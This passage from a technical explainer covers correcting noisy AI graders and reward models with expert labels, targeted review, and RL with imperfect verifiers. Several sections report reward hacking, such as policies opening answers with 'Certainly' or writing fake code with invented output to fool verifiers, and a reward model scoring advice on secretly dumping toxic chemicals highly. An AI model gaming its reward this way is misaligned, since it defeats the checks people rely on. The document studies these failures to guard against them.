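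A developer choosing an expert set faces the same trade-off. If the experts judge only the current policy's answers to medical questions, filters and weights tuned on their labels may improve the choice between those answers but make results worse on other subjects. The developer would miss the harm by testing only on medical answers, and might miss the improvement by testing only on a general benchmark.

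### Overfitting to the expert set

Even a well-chosen expert set contains chance patterns, and a search over example weights can fit them. Suppose experts do not care whether an answer uses bullet points, and that in 100 of their pairs only one of the two answers has them. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 58 to 42 about 13% of the time. If the experts happened to choose the bulleted answer 58 times, raising the weight of every cheaply labelled example that favours bullet points could lower the expert-set loss. The reward model would then learn a preference that the experts do not have.

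The risk of overfitting grows with the number of weights. Driss and colleagues found clear overfitting when they used 3,000 target comparisons to learn a separate weight for each of the 155,577 Arena comparisons. The first few adjustments lowered the loss on held-out comparisons, but later ones raised it while the loss on the target set kept falling, so they used 100 other comparisons to decide when to stop. Their function for calculating weights from text had only 4,609 parameters and performed about as well in a test on 45,000 comparisons, but it still has more parameters than the Expert set has comparisons.

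Reusing the same labels creates a similar risk in curation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the researchers used the human-labelled pairs to select the best reward model, to decide which new pairs to label and as examples for the AI models. After eight rounds, the results on those pairs can look too good. The researchers kept a separate human-labelled set as a check and did not let its scores affect the process.

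A developer with 200 expert labels can spare few for such checks, so it may be safer to learn one weight for each source of cheap labels, or for each of a few broad kinds of answer. With one weight for each of three AI judges, the developer would use the expert labels to estimate three weights instead of 10,000.

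## Choosing which cases the experts judge

Most of the methods so far assume that experts judge a random sample of cases. If a grader is usually right, random review finds few of its mistakes. With an error rate of 5.8%, for example, 200 random reviews find about 12 errors, and the rest only confirm correct verdicts. A developer can instead send experts the cases where an error seems likely. Those cases don't represent the full set, so the developer has to correct for how it chose them.

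### Five rules for selecting cases

| Rule | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A list of the cases | Most rare errors, because few of them enter a small sample |
| Model uncertainty | A probability or stated confidence for each verdict | Errors the grader makes with high confidence |
| Disagreement among cheap signals | At least two signals for each case | Errors that all the signals share |
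| Conflict between policy and proxy reward | The policy's probabilities and the rewards for several responses to each request | Bad responses that both favour |
| Predicted benefit of review | Past cases with both a cheap and an expert label | Kinds of error that the past cases do not contain |

A common measure of uncertainty is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the grader's probability that an answer is good. The measure is 1 when p is 0.50 and falls to 0.10 when p is 0.95.

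The cases where expert review is predicted to help most are not always those where the AI judge is most uncertain. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40% of factual comparisons and experts on 10%. On style comparisons, which even experts find hard, the judge is wrong on 45% and experts on 40%. The judge is more uncertain about style, but 100 expert reviews would prevent about 30 errors on factual comparisons and only about five on style comparisons.

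Every selection rule except random sampling tends to miss confident errors. For example, experts who saw only the pairs on which Kohli's nine AI judges disagreed would miss every error the judges made unanimously.

### The cost of targeted sampling

Suppose that several graders judge 10,000 answers and disagree on 1,000 of them. The developer uses the verdicts of one grader, which is wrong on 40% of the disputed answers and 2% of the others. Experts review each disputed answer with a probability of 50% and each undisputed answer with a probability of 2%. On average, the numbers are as follows:

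| | Answers | Grader's errors | Answers reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 200 |
| Undisputed | 9,000 | 180 | 180 | 3.6 |
| All | 10,000 | 580 | 680 | 203.6 |

The grader is wrong on 30% of the reviewed answers but on only 5.8% of all answers. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this difference by giving each reviewed answer a weight of one divided by its chance of review. A disputed answer has a 50% chance of review and so counts as two answers, while an undisputed one has a 2% chance and counts as 50. The reviewed errors include 200 disputed answers and an average of 3.6 undisputed ones, so the estimated total is 200 × 2 + 3.6 × 50 = 580 errors, or 5.8% of all answers.

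The large weights make the estimate less stable. Each error that experts find among the undisputed answers adds 50 / 10,000, or half a percentage point, to the estimate. If they happen to find two such errors, the estimate is about 5%, and if they find six, about 7%. If experts reviewed no undisputed answers, the estimate would be 4%, and no weighting could correct it.

### Active statistical inference

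Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, add this weighting to prediction-powered inference. Let q be a case's chance of review. The estimate is the average, over all N cases, of

verdict + (expert label − verdict) / q

where the second term counts only for reviewed cases. If q is the same for every case, this is the ordinary bias subtraction described earlier. The variance is

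[variance of label + average of (label − prediction)² × (1/q − 1)] / N

To apply this to the grader's error rate, let the label be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let the prediction always be 0. The variance in the example is then (0.055 + 0.922) / 10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.99 percentage points. Reviewing 680 answers at random would give 0.92 percentage points, so targeting makes the estimate slightly worse here.

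The best q is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. When a verdict is either right or wrong, the expected squared error is the chance of an error. Experts should therefore review disputed answers √(0.40 / 0.02), or about 4.5, times as often as undisputed ones. The example used a ratio of 25.

| Design | Disputed answers reviewed | Undisputed answers reviewed | Largest weight | Standard error, in points | Standard error if 10% of undisputed answers are wrong |
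|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68 | 612 | 15 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| Targeted, as above | 500 | 180 | 50 | 0.99 | 2.14 |
| Average of these two | 284 | 396 | 23 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| Best ratio for 2% errors | 226 | 454 | 20 | 0.73 | 1.39 |

The 680 reviews are worth about 1,090 random ones with the best ratio, but only about 590 with the original targeting. In the last column, graders share more errors, at a rate close to the one Kohli found on unanimous pairs. Heavy targeting then does much worse than random sampling, while the two moderate designs lose little.

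For verdicts that are right or wrong, reviewing cases in proportion to their chance of error gives the same variance as random sampling. The larger weights on the other cases exactly cancel the gain from reviewing doubtful cases more often. For two-way verdicts, Zrnic and Candès nevertheless base q on the uncertainty measure above, which is proportional to the estimated chance of error, and then mix the result with random sampling, often in equal parts. In the example, mixing recovers nearly all of the possible gain and keeps every case's chance of review above zero.

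Zrnic and Candès compared their method with prediction-powered inference on randomly chosen labels. For intervals of the same width, their method needed about 25% fewer labels in a survey of political opinion, over 60% fewer in an analysis of census data and 20–25% fewer in a study of protein structure. When they trained the survey's prediction model on only ten responses and never updated it, the method needed more labels than random sampling (about 17% more, as implied by their reported savings). When they updated the model after every 100 responses, it needed 30–35% fewer.

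### Unreliable confidence scores

An AI judge's stated confidence is convenient for choosing which cases people review, but it can be a poor guide. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o's annotations of political leaning, politeness and misinformation. The chance of human review was proportional to 1 minus the stated confidence, so a case with 80% confidence was 20 times as likely to be reviewed as one with 99%. If GPT-4o were actually wrong on 5% of the cases where it stated 99% confidence and on 20% of those where it stated 80%, the best ratio would be two. In the experiments, the scores were often overconfident, and sampling directly by them often produced wide confidence intervals.

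Li and colleagues therefore use the data to choose the mix of targeted and random sampling. They use a first batch of expert labels to estimate where the model's errors are large, then pick the mix with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in those error estimates. In their experiments, the result was essentially never worse than either random or fully targeted sampling. The theoretical guarantee holds only for large samples, and the outcome depends on how much error in the estimates the method allows for. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same problem by learning a smooth rule that converts uncertainty scores into chances of review.

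Even a half-random mix can fail when errors are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the fraud rate in 142,404 card transactions, 223 of which were fraudulent. At the smallest budget, about 3,560 labels, random sampling would find five or six frauds on average. The researchers ran each method 1,000 times and counted how often its 95% interval contained the true rate.

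| Method | Intervals containing the true share |
|---|---|
| Random sampling, with or without model predictions | 92.1% |
| Targeted, taking transactions in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Targeted, choosing among all remaining transactions | 64.6% |
| Targeted, a rival method that also chooses among all remaining transactions | 63.4% |

The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that such cases contributed to the failure. Including one in the sample produces a large upward correction and a wider interval, but a sample that happens to include none can produce an interval that is too low and too narrow, and the problem won't show in its standard error. A developer would face the same problem when estimating how often a model gives dangerous advice that a grader confidently accepts.

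Wu and colleagues also tested seven other datasets. Their method, which chooses among all remaining cases and updates its model after every label, was more efficient than the fixed-order method in the vast majority of settings. Compared with simpler baselines, including random sampling, the extra adaptation sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Conflict between the policy and the proxy reward

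In reinforcement learning, the cases that most need an expert may be those where training is about to change the policy's behaviour for a bad reason. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for these by comparing the proxy reward with the policy's own probabilities. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to each request from the policy.
2. Compare how the policy and the reward model rank them. The agreement score is the number of pairs of responses they rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.
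3. If agreement is low, calculate a conflict score for each response. This is the absolute difference between its standardised reward and its standardised log-probability.
4. Send the requests with the highest average conflict to experts, up to the budget.
5. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, then train the policy with it.

Standardising a value means subtracting the average over the sampled responses and dividing by the standard deviation. If a response's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 standard deviation below, its conflict score is 2.5.

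When the reward model and the policy conflict, the reward model may be usefully correcting the policy, or it may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, a kind of harm missing from its training data, while the policy gave the response a low probability. The conflict alone does not distinguish the two situations, so experts review both.

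Liu and colleagues deliberately limited the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. For the safety task, the two models were trained on different categories of harm, with one category in common. The researchers sampled eight responses to each request and compared high-conflict cases with the same number of randomly chosen ones. In the results below, the labels came from GPT-4o instead of human experts, and a separate reward model scored the final policies.

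| Conflict threshold | Safety, random (lower is better) | Safety, high conflict | Helpfulness, random (higher is better) | Helpfulness, high conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra labels | 3.92 | – | −2.32 | – |
| Lowest | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Middle | 1.89 | 1.21 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Highest | −1.46 | −3.53 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

High-conflict cases did better than randomly chosen ones in all six comparisons. But a higher conflict threshold selects fewer cases, and the results with random cases also improved as the number of labels fell. Something other than better selection must have caused that improvement, such as variation between training runs or harm from training longer on the extra labels. The paper reports a single value for each setting without a margin of error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

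The conflict score has two other weaknesses. A long response usually has a lower total log-probability than a short one because it contains more tokens, so the score may flag differences in length. Training also makes the policy favour responses with high rewards. If the policy learns to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the bad response will have both a high probability and a high reward, and later rounds will be less likely to send it to an expert.

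### Routing between human and AI judges

A developer labelling preference pairs for training can send each pair to either an expert or an AI judge. Targeting the expert reviews helps much more here than it does in estimating an error rate, because the aim is to replace as many wrong labels as possible. Suppose the 10,000 answers in the example were preference pairs with the same error rates, and the experts were always right. The targeted reviews would replace about 204 wrong labels and leave 3.8% of the labels wrong. The same number of random reviews would replace only 39 and leave 5.4% wrong.

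The remaining errors would be spread unevenly, with 176 of the 376 on pairs where the graders agreed. If those errors follow a pattern, such as favoring long answers, the reward model can still learn it. The developer could estimate the size of the problem by weighting the reviewed pairs, but experts would not have corrected most of those labels.

Routing becomes harder when several experts differ in accuracy and price. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) models this as a *Hidden Utility Bandit*, a bandit problem in which each option, called an arm, produces an item at random. At each step, the agent either chooses an arm and receives the item's utility, without seeing how large it is, or pays a teacher to compare two items. It aims to maximise its total utility minus the cost of asking, with later steps counting for less.

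The teachers share the same preferences but differ in reliability. Their answers follow the formula from the section on weak label sources, with trust value α. The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. With α = 50, a teacher almost always chooses the better item, whether it is better by 1 point or by 5. With α = 0.5, a teacher chooses it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 92% if the gap is 5, so after many comparisons, the frequency of this teacher's mistakes shows how large the gap is. The size of the gap matters if one arm usually gives mediocre items and another gives a mixture of good and bad ones.

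The solution, *Active Teacher Selection*, keeps a probability for each possible set of utilities and each possible behaviour of the arms. Before every step, it simulates future choices to decide whether to pull an arm or ask a teacher, and which teacher. Freedman and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated problems of recommending conferences to a student, running each problem 25 times for 1,000 steps. The teachers were three professors with trust values of 0, 0.01 and 50.

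Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average reward and learned the utilities most accurately. A version that chose when to ask but picked the professor at random typically failed to identify the best conference. The comparison with fixed schedules is less convincing, because those baselines always asked the professor with α = 0.01. If two kinds of paper differ by 6 points, that professor prefers the better one only 51.5% of the time. Two of the baselines still found the best conference about as often as Active Teacher Selection did, though they explored more and earned less.

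In a second simulation, the teachers were COVID-19 tests costing about $1.20, $42 and $62, and the arms were two vaccines and the option of no vaccine. Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. An agent that chose arms at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more on average but did not learn which vaccine was better. Paying for feedback is therefore not always worthwhile within a single run, even if the answer would be useful later.

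The method chooses whom to ask and when, but in these experiments the pairs of items to compare were picked at random. Both problems had only three kinds of item. A reward model for written answers has far too many possible settings to list, and Freedman and colleagues leave applying the method to such models for future work.

### When random review is the better choice

The evidence that targeting helps in training is weaker than these results might suggest. Mallen and Belrose found only a small gain from uncertainty sampling, and selecting samples gave no benefit in an experiment on online feedback, discussed in a later section. One possible reason is that cases the model is uncertain about can be hard for experts too. The experts' labels are then less reliable, and the reward model may learn little from them that applies to other cases.

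Random review is the better choice for a developer's first set of expert labels, because the developer does not yet know whether disagreement or low confidence predicts the grader's mistakes. By labeling a random sample, experts can measure how often the grader is wrong in both high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and the developer can use those rates to decide how often to review each kind of case in the next batch. Random review is also safer when the main concern is a rare error that the cheap signals might miss, although a small random sample may miss it too.

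Random labels are also easier to reuse. If the developer replaces the grader, a random expert set still represents the cases, and the new grader can judge them. A set chosen because the old grader was uncertain needs weights, and it may contain few of the cases that are hard for the new one. To calculate the weights, the developer must have recorded each case's chance of review. If the developer sends experts only the 200 most disputed answers, every other answer has no chance of review, and the developer cannot estimate the overall error rate from the expert labels.

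A developer with 200 expert labels could choose 100 cases at random and 100 from the disputed answers. In the example, about 90 of the random cases would come from the 9,000 answers on which the graders agreed. Even if experts found no errors in those 90, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate for the 9,000 would be about 3%, or nearly 300 wrong verdicts.

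## Reinforcement learning with a noisy reward

When a verifier supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, its errors directly change the policy, which then generates the next answers. The damage depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether its errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Uniform noise shortens the update

If the true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the average reward from the grader in the worked example is

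average noisy reward = (1 − u − v) × true reward + u = 0.7 × true reward + 0.2

The policy gradient is the average, over the policy's answers, of each answer's reward multiplied by the parameter change that would make that answer more probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so a policy cannot make all its answers more probable at once, and these parameter changes average to zero. The constant 0.2 therefore drops out:

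expected noisy gradient = 0.7 × true gradient

The noise reduces the average update to 0.7 times its original size but doesn't change its direction. Chance variation in the rewards stays about the same size, so the developer needs about twice as many answers (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2) for an equally reliable update.

If the error rates u and v add up to 1, the average update is zero and the policy drifts at random. If they add up to more than 1, the average update changes sign. For example, a grader that accepts 40% of good answers and 60% of bad ones multiplies the gradient by −0.2, which trains the policy to write worse answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the experiments in *Rate or Fate?* agreed with these predictions.

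Uniform noise does more harm when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it often does. If noise scales the average reward by 0.7 and leaves the penalty unchanged, the effect is the same as multiplying the penalty by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. The policy then settles closer to the starting model than it would without noise, however long it trains.

The other feature is that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are bad. Error-free verdicts would all be 0 and cause no update. With u = 0.20, the grader accepts at least one of the eight with probability 83%. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.6, while an accepted answer in an evenly split group gets 1. These updates cancel over many groups, but they make training on hard questions much noisier.

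This may explain why false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same u + v. In *Rate or Fate?*, with u + v at 0.70, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Good answers were rare in that experiment, so the verifier had many more chances to make a false positive than a false negative.

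### Errors that turn the update

Case-dependent errors can change the direction of the update. Suppose that half of the policy's answers are good, 40% are ordinary bad answers, and 10% are bad answers that open with a confident phrase. One grader errs at random. Another accepts every bad answer with the confident opening and rejects every other bad answer. Both have u = 0.20 and v = 0.10, so both give an average reward of 0.55. The table shows the average advantage of each kind of answer, defined here as its average reward minus the overall average.

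| Kind of answer | Share | Error-free verdicts | Uniform noise | Case-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Bad, ordinary | 40% | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.55 |
| Bad, confident opening | 10% | −0.50 | −0.35 | +0.45 |

Uniform noise multiplies every advantage by 0.7. Under case-dependent noise, training most strongly reinforces the bad answers with the confident opening. If each kind of answer gains or loses probability in proportion to its advantage, the share of good answers rises to about 76% and then falls towards zero.

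An expert set of 200 random answers would give about the same u and v for both graders. The developer could tell the graders apart by checking which bad answers each one accepted, because the second grader would have accepted all of the roughly 20 that had the confident opening.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns on arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained two small models and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

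False positives that followed a pattern did more harm. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and kept reasoning mostly correctly, but once every answer earned a reward, the rewards gave them nothing more to learn from. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation program code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier.

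The policy did not exploit a trigger word that the verifier accepted only half the time, perhaps because good answers earned more. In the table above, bad answers with a confident opening would earn only 0.50 on average if the grader accepted half of them, well below the 0.90 that good answers earn.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse when a verifier wrongly accepted near misses asymmetrically around the correct number. A verifier that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only stopped the policy from improving further. The collapse probably occurs because a policy can satisfy an asymmetric verifier more reliably by aiming away from the correct number.

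### Backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues, adapts the two corrections for supervised losses to reinforcement learning. The backward correction replaces each verdict with (verdict − u) / (1 − u − v). CleanRM uses the same formula to recover labels, but here u and v are the same for all answers. In the worked example, an acceptance becomes a reward of 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29, and these corrected rewards average 1 over good answers and 0 over bad ones.

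The forward correction needs only v. It multiplies the parameter change for each answer by v if the verifier accepts the answer and by v − 1 if the verifier rejects it. Here these weights are 0.10 and −0.90. They average 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0 for a good answer and 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.90 = −0.70 for a bad one. The update therefore shifts probability to good answers by making bad ones less likely. The expected update is again 0.7 times the true gradient.

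Cai and colleagues justify these corrections by arguing that noisy rewards bias the policy gradient and make the policy learn from the verifier's mistakes. But if the noise is uniform, as they assume, it biases only the gradient's length. The backward correction restores the length but magnifies chance errors by the same factor, so it does not reduce the number of samples needed. The forward weights equal the verdict minus 0.90, and subtracting a constant does not change the expected update.

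When the verifier's error rates vary from case to case, its errors bias the direction of the update, and as with supervised losses, a single pair of error rates cannot correct this. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a bias remains, equal to the covariance between the verifier's errors and the parameter changes among equally correct answers.

GRPO's normalisation also cancels a simple rescaling of rewards. In the first section's example, four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 had advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The backward correction changes the rewards to 1.14, 1.14, −0.29 and −0.29. Their mean is 0.43 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1.

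Cai and colleagues therefore change the normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. The subtraction cancels u in the numerator, so the estimated error rates affect only the step size. Egashira and colleagues likewise say the correction effectively changes the learning rate. For the forward correction, Cai and colleagues subtract no group average. The correction's weights can then influence training through chance variation and GRPO's limits on each update, although the expected direction stays the same.

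### Estimating v through appeals

The forward correction requires an estimate of v that keeps up with the policy. Cai and colleagues obtain it by having a second checker review a sample of the rejections:

1. A rule-based checker marks every answer.
2. Each rejected answer has a 10% chance of going to TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that judges whether the rejection was a mistake.
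3. The number of overturned rejections, divided by 0.10, estimates how many good answers the rules rejected.
4. Dividing this number by itself plus the number of accepted answers gives v.
5. A running average combines 10% of the new estimate with 90% of the old one.

Suppose the rules accept 424 of 1,024 answers and reject 600. TinyV reviews 60 of the rejections and overturns 12, so the rules rejected about 120 good answers in all, and v is 120 / (120 + 424) = 0.22. This assumes that the rules never accept a bad answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV also accepted 10% of the 48 bad answers it reviewed, it would overturn about 17 rejections, and the estimate would be 0.29. A developer could send some of the reviewed answers to an expert to measure this error.

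The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Rules | AI judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
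| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals with the forward correction beat the plain rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models, but they led on only two when the measure was how often at least one of eight attempts was right. Appeals without the correction did worse than the rules on three models, possibly because TinyV accepted some bad answers.

In another test, the researchers set v to 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others, and set u to 0.20. Uncorrected training lowered the smallest Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Noise also reduced the Llama model's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, and both corrections prevented almost all of this loss.

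These gains are too large for the corrections' theory to explain. Even in the worst format, 1 − u − v was 0.35, so uncorrected training should have been slow but still useful. The large losses suggest that training had become unstable. The corrected runs changed both the normalisation and the use of error rates, and the change in normalisation may have produced much of the benefit. The main simulated test cannot separate the two effects, because it compared no training, clean rewards, uncorrected noise and the two corrections, but did not include uncorrected rewards with the new normalisation.

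### Error rates that are not u or v

Cai and colleagues cite false-negative rates of 38% and false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% as evidence that verifiers are unreliable. Neither figure measures v or u for a policy's ordinary answers. The 38% comes from an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. To calculate v, a developer also needs to know how many correct answers the checker accepted. If every accepted answer is correct, v is 28% when the checker rejects half of all answers and 4% when it rejects a tenth.

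The range of 35% to 66.8% applies to AI judges reading answers that begin with a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Cai and colleagues attribute the range to GPT-4o, but Gupta and Joshi, citing the same study, give an average of 14.6% for GPT-4o and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Either way, the errors depend on a phrase the policy can learn to write.

The rates of 33.6% and 16.2% given earlier for an AI verifier on MATH-500 have a similar problem. They are shares of all the answers, so u and v must both be higher. Cai and colleagues' appendix counts 168 false positives and 81 false negatives among 500 answers. Whatever share of the answers was good, u + v was at least 0.96. If half were good, u was 67%, v was 32% and their sum was about 1, so the verdicts contained almost no information. If the AI judge used in training was similarly inaccurate, this would explain its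 poor results.

### Why measurements of noise tolerance conflict

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much noise this kind of training can tolerate, partly because they tested different kinds of noise. In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model wrong positions for objects on a screen. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers. They also trained models to write database queries on 600 public examples, 372 of which contained human errors. The table compares these results with others that Gupta and Joshi report.

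| Errors | Accuracy lost compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|
| Every verdict reversed on 40% of mathematics questions | 3.8 points |
| 10% of individual verdicts on programs reversed | 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Correct mathematics answers rejected by a real rule-based checker | 2.6 points |
| Random wrong screen positions for half of the tasks | 6.0 points |
| The model's own wrong answers as references for every mathematics question | 8.5 to 10.0 points |
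| Human errors in 62% of database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

A wrong reference answer has a different effect from a reversed verdict. If the reference is a random position on the screen, the verifier rejects the correct position, but the policy rarely hits the random one either. Most groups then earn no reward and cause no update, so the main effect is a loss of training data. Xu and colleagues' model still improved from 70.6% to 76.2% when half of the positions were wrong.

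If the reference answer is one of the model's mistakes, the policy already writes that answer often. Zhu and Kang found that the policy earned 149% more reward from wrong references than from correct ones. On such a question, the verifier always accepts one wrong answer and rejects the correct one. The forward correction did not help, even with the true noise rates, because rescaling cannot change which answer the verifier accepts.

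The effect of errors also depends on how they are grouped. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments on code, reversing all verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it more. If all the answers in a group are bad, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards equal and causes no update, but reversing only one gives that answer a large false advantage, as in the group of eight described above.

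The model and the training method also affect the outcome. Qwen2.5-7B learned well with verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they omitted clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit how far an update can change a token's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

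Some training data was also less noisy than researchers thought. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of supposedly wrong answers and came within 5 points of the result from training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers by hand and found that eight were correct. Their full procedure, which used GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and an AI judge, removed 16.4% of the set. When they trained on the rest, the gap on MATH-500 was 9 points.

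Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings of robustness invalid, but their own results are less extreme than that claim. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answers still beat the untrained model and did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. But it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when each had several attempts per problem.

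### Gains from random rewards

A reward decided by a coin flip has u = v = 0.5, so the expected update should be zero. But Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

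The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping. Suppose clipping lets an update raise a token's probability to at most 1.2 times its earlier value. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits random increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so training strengthens the model's existing behaviour.

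One such habit, writing code to solve mathematics problems, was useful for this Qwen model even though it cannot run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and that accuracy tended to rise with it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also suggests that earlier work underestimated the model's initial accuracy because the prompt format did not suit it. Part of the gain may therefore have come from adapting to the format. *Spurious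 Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network and concludes that random rewards activate memorised answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model much, and models from other families also gained from random rewards. It argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and that stronger models benefit more because random rewards reinforce fewer of their mistakes. It also notes that its training data do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorised the test problems.

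*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested two versions of OLMo 2, one saved at the end of the main training on text and the other slightly later. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The number of mistakes rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. What a model has already learned must therefore affect how it responds to random rewards.

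The dispute matters for noise tolerance because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Suppose a noisy verifier raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 25 points, where correct rewards raise it by 29.1. Random rewards alone add 21.4 points, so only 7.7 points of the gain from correct rewards depend on the verdicts being right. The noisy verifier achieves less than half of those 7.7 points, although its total gain is 86% of the gain from correct rewards, which can make the noise look nearly harmless.

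## Over-optimisation and fresh expert feedback

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes even if the reward model agreed well with experts when training began. That early agreement describes only the outputs the policy produced at the time, and training makes the kinds of output that the reward model scores highly more common. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If few responses contain an apology at the start, this mistake hardly lowers the agreement with experts, but it distorts every score once the policy apologises in every response.

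Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, but expert ratings fall when the policy starts producing outputs on which the reward model's errors are larger or systematic. For example, among the answers that experts have judged, longer ones may be better because they contain more information. A reward model that learns to reward length will keep rewarding it even when answers become far too long.

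### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall with a simulated expert, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that labelled pairs of responses in place of people. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised against each proxy either by training a policy with reinforcement learning or by using best-of-n, which samples n responses to a request and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

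They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the simulated expert's score is close to

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

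reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, and returns to zero when d = 4. Larger proxies had a smaller b for best-of-n, so a policy could move further before it got worse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

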